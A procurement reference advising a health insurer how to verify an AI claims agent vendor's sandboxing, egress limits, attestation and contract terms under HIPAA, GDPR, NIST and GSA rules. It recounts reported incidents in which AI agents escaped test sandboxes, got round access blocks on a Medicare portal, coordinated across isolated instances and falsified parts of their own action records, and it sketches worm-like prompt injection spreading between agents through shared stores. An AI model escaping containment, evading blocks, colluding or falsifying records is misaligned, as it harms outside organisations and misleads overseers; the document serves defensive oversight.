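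The insurer can protect itself with little effort by confirming that the auditor is a licensed firm, asking for the firm's latest peer review, and looking up certificates in the issuer's register. It should also read the test descriptions closely. If the report could describe any company, the auditor probably didn't do much testing.

### What US health privacy law requires

The insurer is a "covered entity" under HIPAA, and a vendor that handles patient data for it is a "business associate". The insurer must have a written contract with the vendor before it shares any claims data. The vendor must also have contracts with subcontractors that handle the data, which here include the model provider and the cloud company. The insurer doesn't have to sign anything with those subcontractors, and may not see their contracts unless it asks.

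HIPAA's Security Rule applies directly to business associates and requires them to analyse risks, control access, record activity in systems that hold patient data, protect data in transit and evaluate their own security periodically. It doesn't mention sandboxes or lists of permitted destinations. A separate rule limits most uses of data to the minimum necessary, which supports giving the agent 40,000 files instead of the whole database. After a breach, the vendor has up to 60 days from discovery to tell the insurer.

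The law doesn't give the insurer much evidence. It requires a contract that opens the vendor's records to the health department, but the contract doesn't have to give the insurer access. The insurer can accept the vendor's written promise without checking it, but must act if it learns of a serious violation.

In January 2025 the health department proposed requiring business associates to verify in writing, at least once every 12 months, that they had put the required technical safeguards in place. Someone with security expertise would have to analyse the systems, and someone with authority would have to certify that the analysis was accurate. The proposal would also require network segmentation, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. The expert could be a vendor employee, so the verification would still be a self-attestation, though more detailed than what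 most vendors offer now.

The department's regulatory agenda gave May 2026 as the target for a final rule, but that date is not binding. The insurer's lawyers need to check the Federal Register for a final rule and its compliance date. If there is no final rule, the insurer can get yearly verification only by requiring it in the contract.

### What EU data protection law requires

If the claims concern people in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply. The insurer is then the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the vendor is the "processor", which acts for it. Under Article 28, the insurer may use only processors that give sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must require the vendor to:

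- process the data only on the insurer's documented instructions
- get the insurer's authorisation before it brings in another processor, and pass on the same duties
- delete or return the data at the end
- supply the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits and inspections

The last duty gives the insurer a legal basis for most of the checks in this reference. HIPAA does not provide that basis. The first duty suits an egress policy because the insurer can attach its list of destinations to the contract as a documented instruction. A connection to any destination not on the list is then a breach of that instruction as well as a security failure.

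Article 32 of the GDPR requires security suited to the risk, and includes regular testing among the measures to consider. It sets no testing interval and doesn't mention sandboxing. A vendor can use an approved certification to help show that it complies, but certification alone doesn't prove compliance. Many of the documents that vendors offer, including ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, aren't approved GDPR certifications.

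### NIST's control overlays for agents

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is the basis for security requirements across the US government. NIST is preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system, for single agents and for groups of agents. *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a June guide for developers, expected the overlays to be published in late 2026 or 2027. A vendor that claims to follow an overlay should name the document and say whether it is a draft. For coding agents, the guide interprets the existing least-privilege control as requiring limited file access, network restrictions and permissions for each tool.

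The insurer can already use the NIST SP 800-53 control catalogue. Control SC-7(5) covers the egress policy by requiring an organisation to refuse network traffic by default and allow it by exception. SC-7(10) requires it to prevent data from being taken out and to run exfiltration tests at intervals it chooses. A vendor that sells to US agencies will know both controls by number.

| Instrument | Isolation | Outbound limits | Testing | Frequency |
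|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 (Type 2) | General access criteria, with controls that the vendor chooses | Transmission to authorised users and processes, but no list of destinations | An auditor samples evidence | Usually yearly |
| ISO 27001 | Separate networks, unless the vendor justifies leaving them out | Web filtering and leak prevention, on the same condition | An accredited body audits the management system | Every three years, with yearly surveillance |
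| ISO 42001 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | As for ISO 27001 | As for ISO 27001 |
| HITRUST with AI certification | Set requirements, for the systems in scope | Set requirements on network boundaries | An outside assessor scores them and HITRUST reviews the scores | Every one or two years |
| AI Controls Matrix | Separation between customers | Authorised connections only, each with a documented reason | Self-assessment or outside audit | Yearly review of network settings |
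| AIUC-1 | Separation between customers, with a sandbox optional | Approved services, with network rules as one option | AIUC tests the agent and an accredited auditor checks the controls | Quarterly tests, yearly audit |
| HIPAA | Access controls, but no sandbox | Protection of data in transit, but no list of destinations | The vendor evaluates itself | Periodic (yearly verification under the 2025 proposal) |
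| GDPR | Whatever suits the risk | The controller's instructions, and authorisation for new processors | Regular testing, plus the controller's right to audit | No fixed interval |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Separation of running programs | Refusal by default (SC-7(5)) | Exfiltration tests, if the organisation selects SC-7(10) | The organisation decides |

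## How does such evidence differ from trust in a vendor's reputation?

Reputation-based trust is confidence drawn from a vendor's name, record and stake in future business instead of from evidence about the running system. Suppose two vendors bid for the insurer's work. One is famous, but its SOC 2 report does not cover the agent's sandbox. The other, a two-year-old company unknown to the insurer, offers an attestation report, a signed egress record and a trial account for refusal tests. If the insurer chose the famous vendor, it would be relying on reputation-based trust.

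### What a good reputation tells a purchaser

A reputation is partly a record of past conduct. A vendor that has handled medical data for ten years without a known leak has probably developed some good habits. But it may have spent most of those years running ordinary hosted software rather than AI agents, and the record includes only the failures that somebody noticed and reported.

A large vendor also has the resources to hire security engineers, pay outside testers and compensate customers after a breach. This shows that it could build a good sandbox, but not that it built one for this agent.

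Finally, a well-known vendor has future sales to lose. Forlini reported in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) that one security incident was costing OpenAI millions. The threat of such losses is most effective when customers can tell who caused a leak, which is often difficult when several companies hold the same claim text. A small vendor may also have more to lose than a large one if the insurer provides a third of its income.

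| | Reputation | Evidence about the running system |
|---|---|---|
| What it refers to | A whole company over several years | One sandbox, one policy or one run |
| How fresh it is | It changes months or years after the conduct does | An attestation report may be minutes old, and a refusal test a day old |
| Who can check it | Anyone can read about it, but few people can verify it | Anyone with the reference values, the logs and the skill to use them |
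| What it misses | New products, and failures that nobody noticed or reported | Anything outside the stated claim, such as the conduct of staff |
| What happens when it is wrong | The purchaser usually finds out after the harm, and may have no false statement to point to | A specific claim turns out to be false, but a flaw in common hardware can undermine many vendors' reports at once |

The last row matters in a dispute because a log entry can disprove a signed claim about destinations. If a vendor is merely "known for security", a leak doesn't contradict anything it said.

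### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested how far a well-known vendor's reputation can be trusted. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. The agents had found previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied those packages, and that service could reach the internet.

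A longer account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand how serious the problem was, so testing resumed after engineers rebuilt the service. The agents then got out again. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access in its timeline.

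Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. If an agent can alter a vendor's log, the log can therefore be wrong even when everyone at the vendor is honest.

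The investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but its independence was limited. OpenAI set the period covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A purchaser couldn't have ordered such an investigation, because it depended on OpenAI's consent.

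### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's review

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister of Australia, said in *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had met repeated blocks and found a way round them. The government had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public mailbox. Albanese said this had taken "way too long".

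Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show where some of that time went. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, at least 29 days before the company sent the email. The agency that runs the portal didn't notice the email for almost a day and a half, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

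In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) reported that the Medicare portal was not the only government system involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it delayed giving the agencies a detailed account because it wanted to finish investigating first.

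That reason is understandable, but it wouldn't help an insurer that needs to cancel credentials or warn patients. The law might not help either, because if the clock started on 12 August, a 29-day wait would be well within the 60 days HIPAA gives a business associate to report a breach.

Anthropic discovered its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's July disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the company's models reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

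Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and believed this itself, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment had left a connection open. By the time of the report, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Spot checks would probably have missed it too, because a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

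The insurer can't avoid the problem by picking the most respected model developer, because these two companies weren't exceptions. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists incidents in August involving Meta, the Chinese developer Moonshot and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

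### Would better evidence have prevented these incidents?

A refusal test would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, because a single attempt to reach an outside address would have succeeded. Anthropic lists validating all internet access paths among the precautions that could have helped.

OpenAI's case is harder because the agents left through an approved service with flaws that nobody knew about. An ordinary refusal test would still have shown the sandbox blocking direct connections. A signed egress record kept at the sandbox's exit might have listed only approved connections to that service. A separate record of the service's own traffic would have been more likely to reveal a problem. Attestation might not have helped in either case, since it doesn't show that software or settings are sound.

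Such evidence is therefore more useful for finding configuration mistakes than for revealing new flaws. The insurer's best protection against a repeat of OpenAI's problem is to have fewer openings in the sandbox. Its egress policy doesn't allow access to a package service, so the vendor should install everything the agent needs before the run.

### What the companies can say in reply

All the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents described here happened during internal training or tests, not in products customers were using. Developers often switch off safeguards in hacking tests to measure what a model can do without them. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident didn't affect customer data. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software.

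This is a good reason not to apply the test results directly to a deployed claims agent. But the insurer's vendor writes its own instructions and control software, so it can't assume the same reduction. The Medicare case is also closer to the insurer's situation than a hacking test is. That agent lacked the usual safeguards, but it had an ordinary research task and went too far when a website refused its requests. A claims agent will also sometimes get an "access denied" message.

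The companies can also point out that they disclosed these events. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered might never have known otherwise. If the insurer ranked vendors by known incidents, a company that searched 141,006 runs and published the results could rank below one that never looked. The insurer should give vendors credit for searching and reporting, and be somewhat suspicious of a clean record if the vendor can't explain how it would have detected a problem.

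Voluntary disclosure has gaps. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

The insurer can use dates to compare vendors' records of giving notice after incidents. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, although it hadn't reached one of them when it published its report three days later. OpenAI took weeks to notify Australia. Both delays are better evidence of how the insurer might be treated after a leak than a general impression of the company is.

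People who study AI disagree about what caused the incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle position between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely attributed the incidents to a failure to give models the right aims. The insurer can check a vendor's sandbox without settling this dispute, since the agents got past their limits on either account.

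### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

Agents may still be able to influence one another even if each runs in a sound sandbox. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, considers this problem from a cryptographer's viewpoint and presents the post mainly as an attempt to referee other people's arguments.

Willison (2026) quotes Green, who points out that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but changed one another's behavior by leaving instructions in a shared store of software packages. Email, Slack or shared documents could carry such instructions between personal agents in everyday use. Green argues that this provides both things needed for a worm, an attack that spreads from one system to the next: a message that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. Green notes that OpenAI has published evidence of models spreading self-copying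 instructions, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a test.

The insurer's egress policy has an opening of this kind because it lets each agent write an explanation of up to 500 characters in the claims database. A hostile sentence in one claim could make the agent copy that sentence into its explanation. If another agent later reads the explanation, perhaps to prepare a letter to the clinic, the sentence may hijack that agent too. Every sandbox would still be intact, every connection would go to an approved destination, and every attestation report would be valid.

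The insurer can close this route by having agents choose explanations from a fixed list. If it needs free-text explanations, it should let only people read them, or at least treat them as untrusted when another agent reads them. It should also look for other places where one agent can write and another can read, such as ticket systems and shared notes.

A sandbox also can't prevent an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a gym-booking agent that cancelled a reservation it should not have cancelled. No isolation boundary would have stopped the agent, because it used access that someone had legitimately given it. The insurer's agent could likewise submit a wrong finding through an approved connection, and the egress record would show nothing unusual.

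### The case for reputation

A vendor's reputation can reflect conduct that nobody thought to cover in an attestation. The insurer can specify destinations, retention periods and tests, but it can't foresee every decision the vendor will face, such as whether to pause the service on a Sunday because of an unexplained log entry, or whether to mention a mistake that no check would reveal. Past customers can describe how the vendor behaved in such situations.

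Checking a vendor's reputation by calling three existing customers takes an afternoon, whereas building a gateway takes weeks. If the agent handled only published medical codes, a good reputation and a short refusal test might be enough. The extra evidence is easier to justify when the agent handles 40,000 patients' claims.

A well-known vendor may also face more public pressure after a failure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers to answer for the Medicare incident. Lawmakers might have less influence over a small vendor that could close and leave its customers with the losses.

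A purchaser that insists on proof must still rely on reputation, because attestation moves trust to other parties. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes an attestation as a signed assertion, not a guarantee. Its meaning depends on the system that produced it, how well the signing key is protected and whether the verifier understands what it asserts. The table shows how this affects the insurer.

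| Evidence | What the insurer no longer takes on the vendor's word | Whom it has to trust instead |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | Which software the machine started | The chip maker, the cloud operator that guards the building, and whoever reviewed the code |
| Egress record with outside anchoring | That nobody rewrote the log later | The ledger's operator, and whoever checked that the recorder works |
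| Audit report | That the controls exist and worked in the cases tested | The auditor |
| Refusal test | That the sandbox blocks the connections tested | Its own testers |

The insurer will probably judge a chip maker or cloud operator mostly by reputation, because it can't inspect a processor's design or guard a data centre. The insurer's choice of trust anchor determines which of these companies it must rely on. Jin and colleagues argue that anchoring trust in the hardware or cloud service already in use avoids adding an outside auditor. They also expect most casual users to accept the community's judgment of which guardrails are good, so their system still depends partly on reputation.

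Moving trust to the chip maker is still worthwhile. A large chip maker has many customers, outside researchers look for flaws in its products, and it has little to gain from helping one vendor win the insurer's contract. The disadvantage is that if researchers find a way to forge one chip maker's reports, the insurer may have to doubt every vendor that uses its chips.

### How proof helps unknown vendors

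If purchasers rely on reputation alone, a new vendor cannot show that it is better than a famous one. Jin and colleagues expect AI-assisted programming to produce many more small developers of agents, some of them malicious. In such a market, honest developers can win users and partners by proving their safeguards, and users can compare agents by their proven safeguards. A small company can afford the hardware used in their experiment, although staff time may cost much more.

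A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a test can change the insurer's view. Suppose a sound egress control passes the insurer's refusal test 99% of the time, failing occasionally because of an unrelated fault. A faulty control passes 20% of the time, because the test doesn't cover every weakness. Before testing, the insurer thinks the unknown vendor's control has a 50% chance of being sound and the respected vendor's has a 90% chance.

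For the unknown vendor, the chance that the control is sound after one pass is

(0.50 × 0.99) / (0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.495 / 0.595 ≈ 83%.

For a second, independent test, the insurer repeats the calculation, starting from 83%. After a failed test, the insurer uses 1% in place of 99% and 80% in place of 20%.

| Vendor | Before any test | After one pass | After two independent passes | After one failure instead |
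|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 50% | 83% | 96% | About 1% |
| Respected | 90% | 98% | More than 99% | About 10% |

After passing one test, the unknown vendor is still less likely to have a sound control than a respected vendor that nobody has tested. After a second pass, its chance is 96%, compared with 90% for the respected vendor. The respected vendor can regain the lead by passing a single test, so it has good reason to accept one. If it fails, its chance drops to 10% despite its reputation.

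An unknown vendor can start as low as 27% and still reach 90% after two passes. But if the insurer has reason to suspect fraud and starts the vendor at 5%, two passes raise the figure only to 56%.

The result depends even more on the quality of the tests. If the second test repeats the same attempts on the same machine, a faulty control that passed once will probably pass again, and the figure stays near 83%. If the vendor can recognise the test and prepare a special sandbox, a faulty control might pass 90% of the time. One pass would then raise the figure for the unknown vendor from 50% to only 52%. The insurer should therefore vary its methods or have a different team run the second test.

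The percentages also apply to only one control. Two passes on outbound connections are almost no evidence of whether the vendor's staff read old claims or keep forgotten backups. On those matters the unknown vendor is still at 50% and the respected vendor at 90%, which is a legitimate reason to prefer the respected one.

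## What should the written requirement say?

Whichever vendor it picks, the insurer can insist on evidence only if the contract requires it. Many public contracts contain little about security. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) covers thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, and classes 77% of their provisions as boilerplate and 3.0% as addressing cybersecurity. These percentages don't measure the quality of the provisions, though, and a single precise clause can protect a purchaser better than several general ones.

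### A clause that a vendor can fail

A vague clause might read:

> The Vendor shall maintain industry-standard sandboxing and appropriate network controls.

Nearly any vendor could sign this, because "sandbox" covers so many kinds of isolation. After a leak, the lawyers would argue about the word "appropriate". A testable clause might read:

> During each run, the Supervisor shall refuse every request that Egress Policy version 3 does not allow, and shall record each request before forwarding or refusing it. Forwarding even one request that the policy does not allow is a breach.

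The clause specifies the policy, the period, the component responsible and the event that counts as failure. The insurer can test compliance by attempting a forbidden request.

Published terms mostly fall between these two examples. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a March draft from the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, forbids contractors to send or store government data "outside of the agreed-upon premises or authorized services". That amounts to an outbound limit, which becomes testable once someone attaches a list of authorised services. The draft also requires "adequate" protection through access controls, "policy enforcement points", labelling "and/or" encryption. A policy enforcement point is roughly what this reference calls a supervisor, but a contractor can leave it out because the list is joined by "and/or".

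GSA has since replaced the draft with a final clause, in force from 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends isolating agents in "enclaves with no write access to logs" and restricting them to an approved list of tools. This is advice, so a purchaser who wants it followed has to write it into the contract.

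The closest published match to an egress attestation is in GLACIS's *AI Vendor Runtime Evidence Checklist* (2026), for vendors whose systems handle patient data. It calls for signed records made where data would leave the vendor's environment, with a second signature from an independent witness. The vendor also has to supply a sample record that the purchaser can verify before signing the contract, which is a useful test that takes little effort. But GLACIS sells this kind of evidence, and its checklist requires a particular record format. The insurer should specify what a record has to prove and accept any documented format that meets that requirement.

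### Three tiers of evidence

Requiring the same evidence for every agent would waste money on harmless jobs. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) sorts healthcare AI into four impact levels, and separately by how sensitive its data is. It rates coding assistance that a person reviews as medium impact and fraud detection that automatically denies claims as high impact.

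Those levels mainly measure the harm from a wrong answer. The risk of a leak depends more on what the agent can read and how freely it can act, and a medium-impact agent may read as many patient files as a high-impact one. The three tiers below are this reference's proposal, not an existing standard.

| Data the agent can read | Fixed tools only | Can run code, or keeps notes between jobs |
|---|---|---|
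| Nothing personal or confidential | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Personal or confidential data with identifying details removed | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Identifiable medical or financial records | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |

If free-text notes could still identify someone, the file belongs in the bottom row even without a name on it.

| Tier | Evidence the vendor owes | What the weaker evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|
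| 1 | A description of the sandbox, the egress policy, exported settings and a passed refusal test | Documents alone would miss a sandbox that never starts, or a supervisor that logs violations without blocking them |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus a signed egress record that the purchaser compares with its own logs | Tests alone would miss what happens between them |
| 3 | Tier 2, plus hardware attestation of the agent's machine and the supervisor, with the record signed by the attested supervisor | A signed record alone would miss a recorder that the vendor had replaced, and an administrator reading claims from memory |

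Suppose one of the vendor's engineers opens an extra destination for four hours. If the insurer runs one short test a day at a random time, it has about a 17% chance (4/24) of testing during those hours. The main reason for Tier 2 is that an egress record would still list every request that passed through the supervisor to that destination.

Tier 3 is for cases where the insurer can't accept the vendor's word about the recorder itself. The insurer's agent belongs there because it reads identifiable claims and can write and run scripts. The vendor's current offer would fail Tier 3 because its Firecracker VMs aren't confidential VMs. The vendor could build what Tier 3 requires, or remove the agent's ability to run scripts and qualify for Tier 2. The second option is cheaper and makes the agent safer.

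### The annex for the insurer's agent

Here is a hypothetical Tier 3 annex. The insurer's lawyers would need to adapt it to the main contract and its governing law.

1. **Scope.** This annex covers the agent, its tools and connectors, the supervisor, the model, and every machine that handles readable claims. It overrides the Vendor's online terms.
2. **Isolation.** The Vendor shall process each claim in a new confidential virtual machine and delete that machine afterwards. Nothing inside it may change the supervisor, the egress policy or the log.
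3. **Outbound limits.** The supervisor shall run in a separate confidential virtual machine. It shall allow only the requests in the attached Egress Policy, version 3, and refuse all others, including name lookups.
4. **Evidence before data.** The Purchaser's key server will release the key to a claim only after the agent's machine and the supervisor supply fresh attestation reports that match approved reference values. The supervisor's report shall include the hash of the egress policy.
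5. **Record.** The supervisor shall record each request before forwarding or refusing it, sign the record with a key identified in its attestation report, and send the Purchaser the latest hash every ten seconds. The Vendor shall deliver the full record within 24 hours of each run, in a form that the Purchaser can verify without the Vendor's software.
6. **Tests.** The Purchaser may test the production service at any time, using invented claims and no more than 100 attempts an hour.
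7. **Renewal.** The Vendor shall support a full refusal test every three months, and supply new evidence after each change in the attached schedule.
8. **Incidents.** The Vendor shall notify the Purchaser within 24 hours after the Vendor or a subcontractor first records a suspected breach of this annex, and send daily updates until the Vendor has resolved it.
9. **Subcontractors.** Only the companies on the attached list may handle claims. The Vendor is responsible for their compliance. The model provider shall supply attestation reports for the machines that read claim text.
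10. **Failure.** If a check fails or its evidence is missing, the Purchaser may stop all processing at once. The Vendor has ten working days to repair the cause and pass the check. The Purchaser may terminate the contract if the Vendor does not, or if the Vendor has falsified evidence.

The first clause follows the final GSA clause, which takes precedence over conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Without such wording, a vendor's standard terms might let it change subcontractors by updating a web page.

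The limit of 100 attempts an hour keeps testing from slowing the vendor's service. GSA's draft gives the government a broader right to test the production system "at any time using its own benchmarks", and the government has no duty to reveal them. Keeping the test cases private makes sense for the insurer too.

### Changes that require new evidence

A buyer needs time to act on a notice of a model change. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Zava doesn't assume that private buyers have GSA's bargaining power, and prioritizes terms that connect a promised right to something the buyer can test.

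The insurer's annex could use the schedule below. The 30-day periods follow GSA's draft, which proposed 30 days' access to a major new model before the old one is removed and 30 days' notice of a new service provider.

| Change | Notice before the change | New evidence | Until the insurer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 days, with access to both models | Results from invented claims that contain hostile instructions | The old model continues |
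| New subcontractor, or a new location for the data | 30 days | The subcontractor's terms and its own evidence | No claims go there |
| New tool, egress policy or supervisor | 10 working days | New reference values and a full refusal test | The old version continues |
| Urgent security fix | As soon as the vendor decides to make it | New reference values at once, and a short refusal test the same day | The run pauses |

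The last row needs a named person at the insurer who can approve new values at short notice. Otherwise the key server will reject the repaired machine, and the vendor will be tempted to delay the repair.

According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the final GSA clause gives a contractor up to seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards. Seven days would be too long for a change to the insurer's egress policy, because the agent would finish all 40,000 claims in ten hours if the vendor ran ten VMs at once and each claim took nine seconds.

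### Incidents and failed checks

GSA's draft requires notice within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. The final clause also requires notice within 72 hours, for a "material violation" of the clause. The annex sets a 24-hour limit because the insurer may have to cancel credentials, and it leaves out "material" so that the vendor doesn't decide which breaches matter.

When the notification period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare incident at least 29 days before the company told Australia. Under clause 8, the 24 hours would have started when the team first recorded it.

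The draft also requires contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days after an incident. This doesn't help if the vendor deletes the logs before anyone discovers the incident. Anthropic found in late July that its models had entered other organisations' systems as early as April. The insurer should therefore keep its own copy of each egress record, without claim contents, for at least a year.

When a check fails, the insurer must be able to stop the agent before anyone determines who was at fault. As Will quotes it, the final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time". Termination is more serious, so it is fair to give the vendor a chance to fix the problem first. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and an opportunity to cure among the contractor protections in GSA's June draft. The annex makes an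 exception for falsified evidence, because a technical repair can't restore trust in the vendor's records.

Foley & Lardner's *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors* recommends acceptance tests with service credits or termination as remedies. It also warns about liability caps tied only to the contract's fees, since a cheap tool can expose a lot of data. Suppose the insurer pays $150,000 a year in fees, and a leak costs $10 per patient in letters and support. A leak of all 40,000 files, each for a different patient, would cost $400,000, and a cap of one year's fees would leave the insurer to pay $250,000. The insurer should negotiate a separate, higher cap for data breaches.

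### Which duties pass to subcontractors

GSA's drafts show how hard it is to decide which companies a requirement should reach. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the June draft extended duties to developers, operators and integrators that might not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download such a model, so its developer may not know that a contractor is using it.

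An Nvidia executive quoted by Will proposed a better rule: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. The insurer can use the same rule. If the vendor runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer never receives a claim and so has no obligations to the insurer. A company that runs the model as a service does have obligations, because it receives almost all of the data.

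Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises healthcare organisations to confirm that their HIPAA agreements explicitly permit access by every company involved, including subcontractors and hosting providers. The insurer should know what data each company on its list receives, how long the company keeps it and whether the company can pass it on. Subcontractors also need a shorter deadline for reporting incidents to the vendor, such as 12 hours, so that the vendor can meet its own 24-hour deadline.

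Under the final GSA clause, contractors show compliance partly through attestations from subcontractors. These may be only self-attestations, which are too weak for a model provider that reads identifiable claims. Clause 9 therefore requires hardware evidence, which Cohere's encrypted service, for example, can supply. A small vendor can't rewrite a large model provider's contract, but it can choose a provider whose standard service meets the requirement.

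### Objections to the requirement

Cost is a weak objection to Tier 1, which takes the insurer about a week of work. It is a stronger objection to Tier 3 because someone has to review the supervisor's code and approve each new version, though the machines add little cost, as the guardrail experiment showed. Purchasers could share the review work. The Federation of American Scientists describes cooperative agreements in which one state negotiates a contract that others adopt. But if the first purchaser makes a mistake, everyone who joins is bound by the same bad terms.

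Vendors may object that the evidence would reveal trade secrets. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring. The insurer can accept a similar exemption for the agent's prompts and business logic, but it shouldn't accept one for the egress policy, the supervisor or the list of subcontractors, because those determine where patients' data can go. If the vendor considers its supervisor secret, the insurer can accept an outside reviewer's signed measurement instead.

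Heavy requirements can also exclude small vendors, and PSC warned GSA about disproportionate compliance burdens. The insurer can reduce the problem by asking for proof of specific claims instead of an expensive certificate, and by running the refusal test at its own expense. Small vendors may benefit from this, since proof can make up for a lack of reputation. Some still won't be able to meet Tier 3, so the insurer will lose some good products, which is acceptable when the data is identifiable medical records.

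For some products, nobody can supply the evidence yet. Airlock, the research system that comes closest to the annex, needs hardware features that no commercial processor had when its designers tested it. A vendor can assemble something similar from existing confidential VMs, but this may take several months. PSC asked GSA for a phased timeline, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in stages. The insurer could start with Tier 2 evidence and 500 claims that can't identify anyone, and set a date for Tier 3. If the vendor misses that date, it doesn't receive identifiable claims. Any exception should have an expiry date and the signature of a manager who accepts the risk.

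The most serious objection is that purchasers will collect evidence and never read it. An unread attestation report would deserve the same criticism as the withdrawn federal self-attestation form. The insurer's policy allows up to 18 requests per claim, so one run could produce 720,000 log entries, more than anyone will read.

The annex deals with part of this by automating the most important check, so that the agent can't read the claim without a valid attestation report. Log reconciliation can also be automated, so that a person sees only the mismatches. Each remaining item needs a named reader and an agreed response to a failure. The insurer can test its own staff by making a few forbidden attempts without telling them and seeing whether anyone reports the resulting entries within a day. The insurer should remove from the contract any item that none of its staff would act on.

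### When a vendor refuses

The insurer should first ask which clause the vendor rejects and why. A vendor that can't supply hardware attestation may simply have an older product. A vendor that won't list its subcontractors, report incidents or allow a refusal test is more worrying, because these take little effort. The Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that some vendors won't sign a healthcare organisation's HIPAA agreement. The insurer can't lawfully give such a vendor identifiable claims, whatever other evidence the vendor offers.

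If the refusal concerns evidence alone, the insurer has four options.

| Option | What it changes | When it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Send less data | With 500 claims, the vendor can leak at most 500 | The job needs all the claims, or even a small leak would be serious |
| Mask the data | Tier 2 evidence is enough if nothing left in the file identifies a patient | The agent needs free-text notes that may identify someone |
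| Host the agent itself | The insurer controls the sandbox and no longer needs the vendor's evidence about it | The insurer lacks a capable cloud team, or claims still go to an outside model without adequate protection |
| Don't buy | No claims leave the insurer for this job | The insurer still has to check its billing codes some other way |

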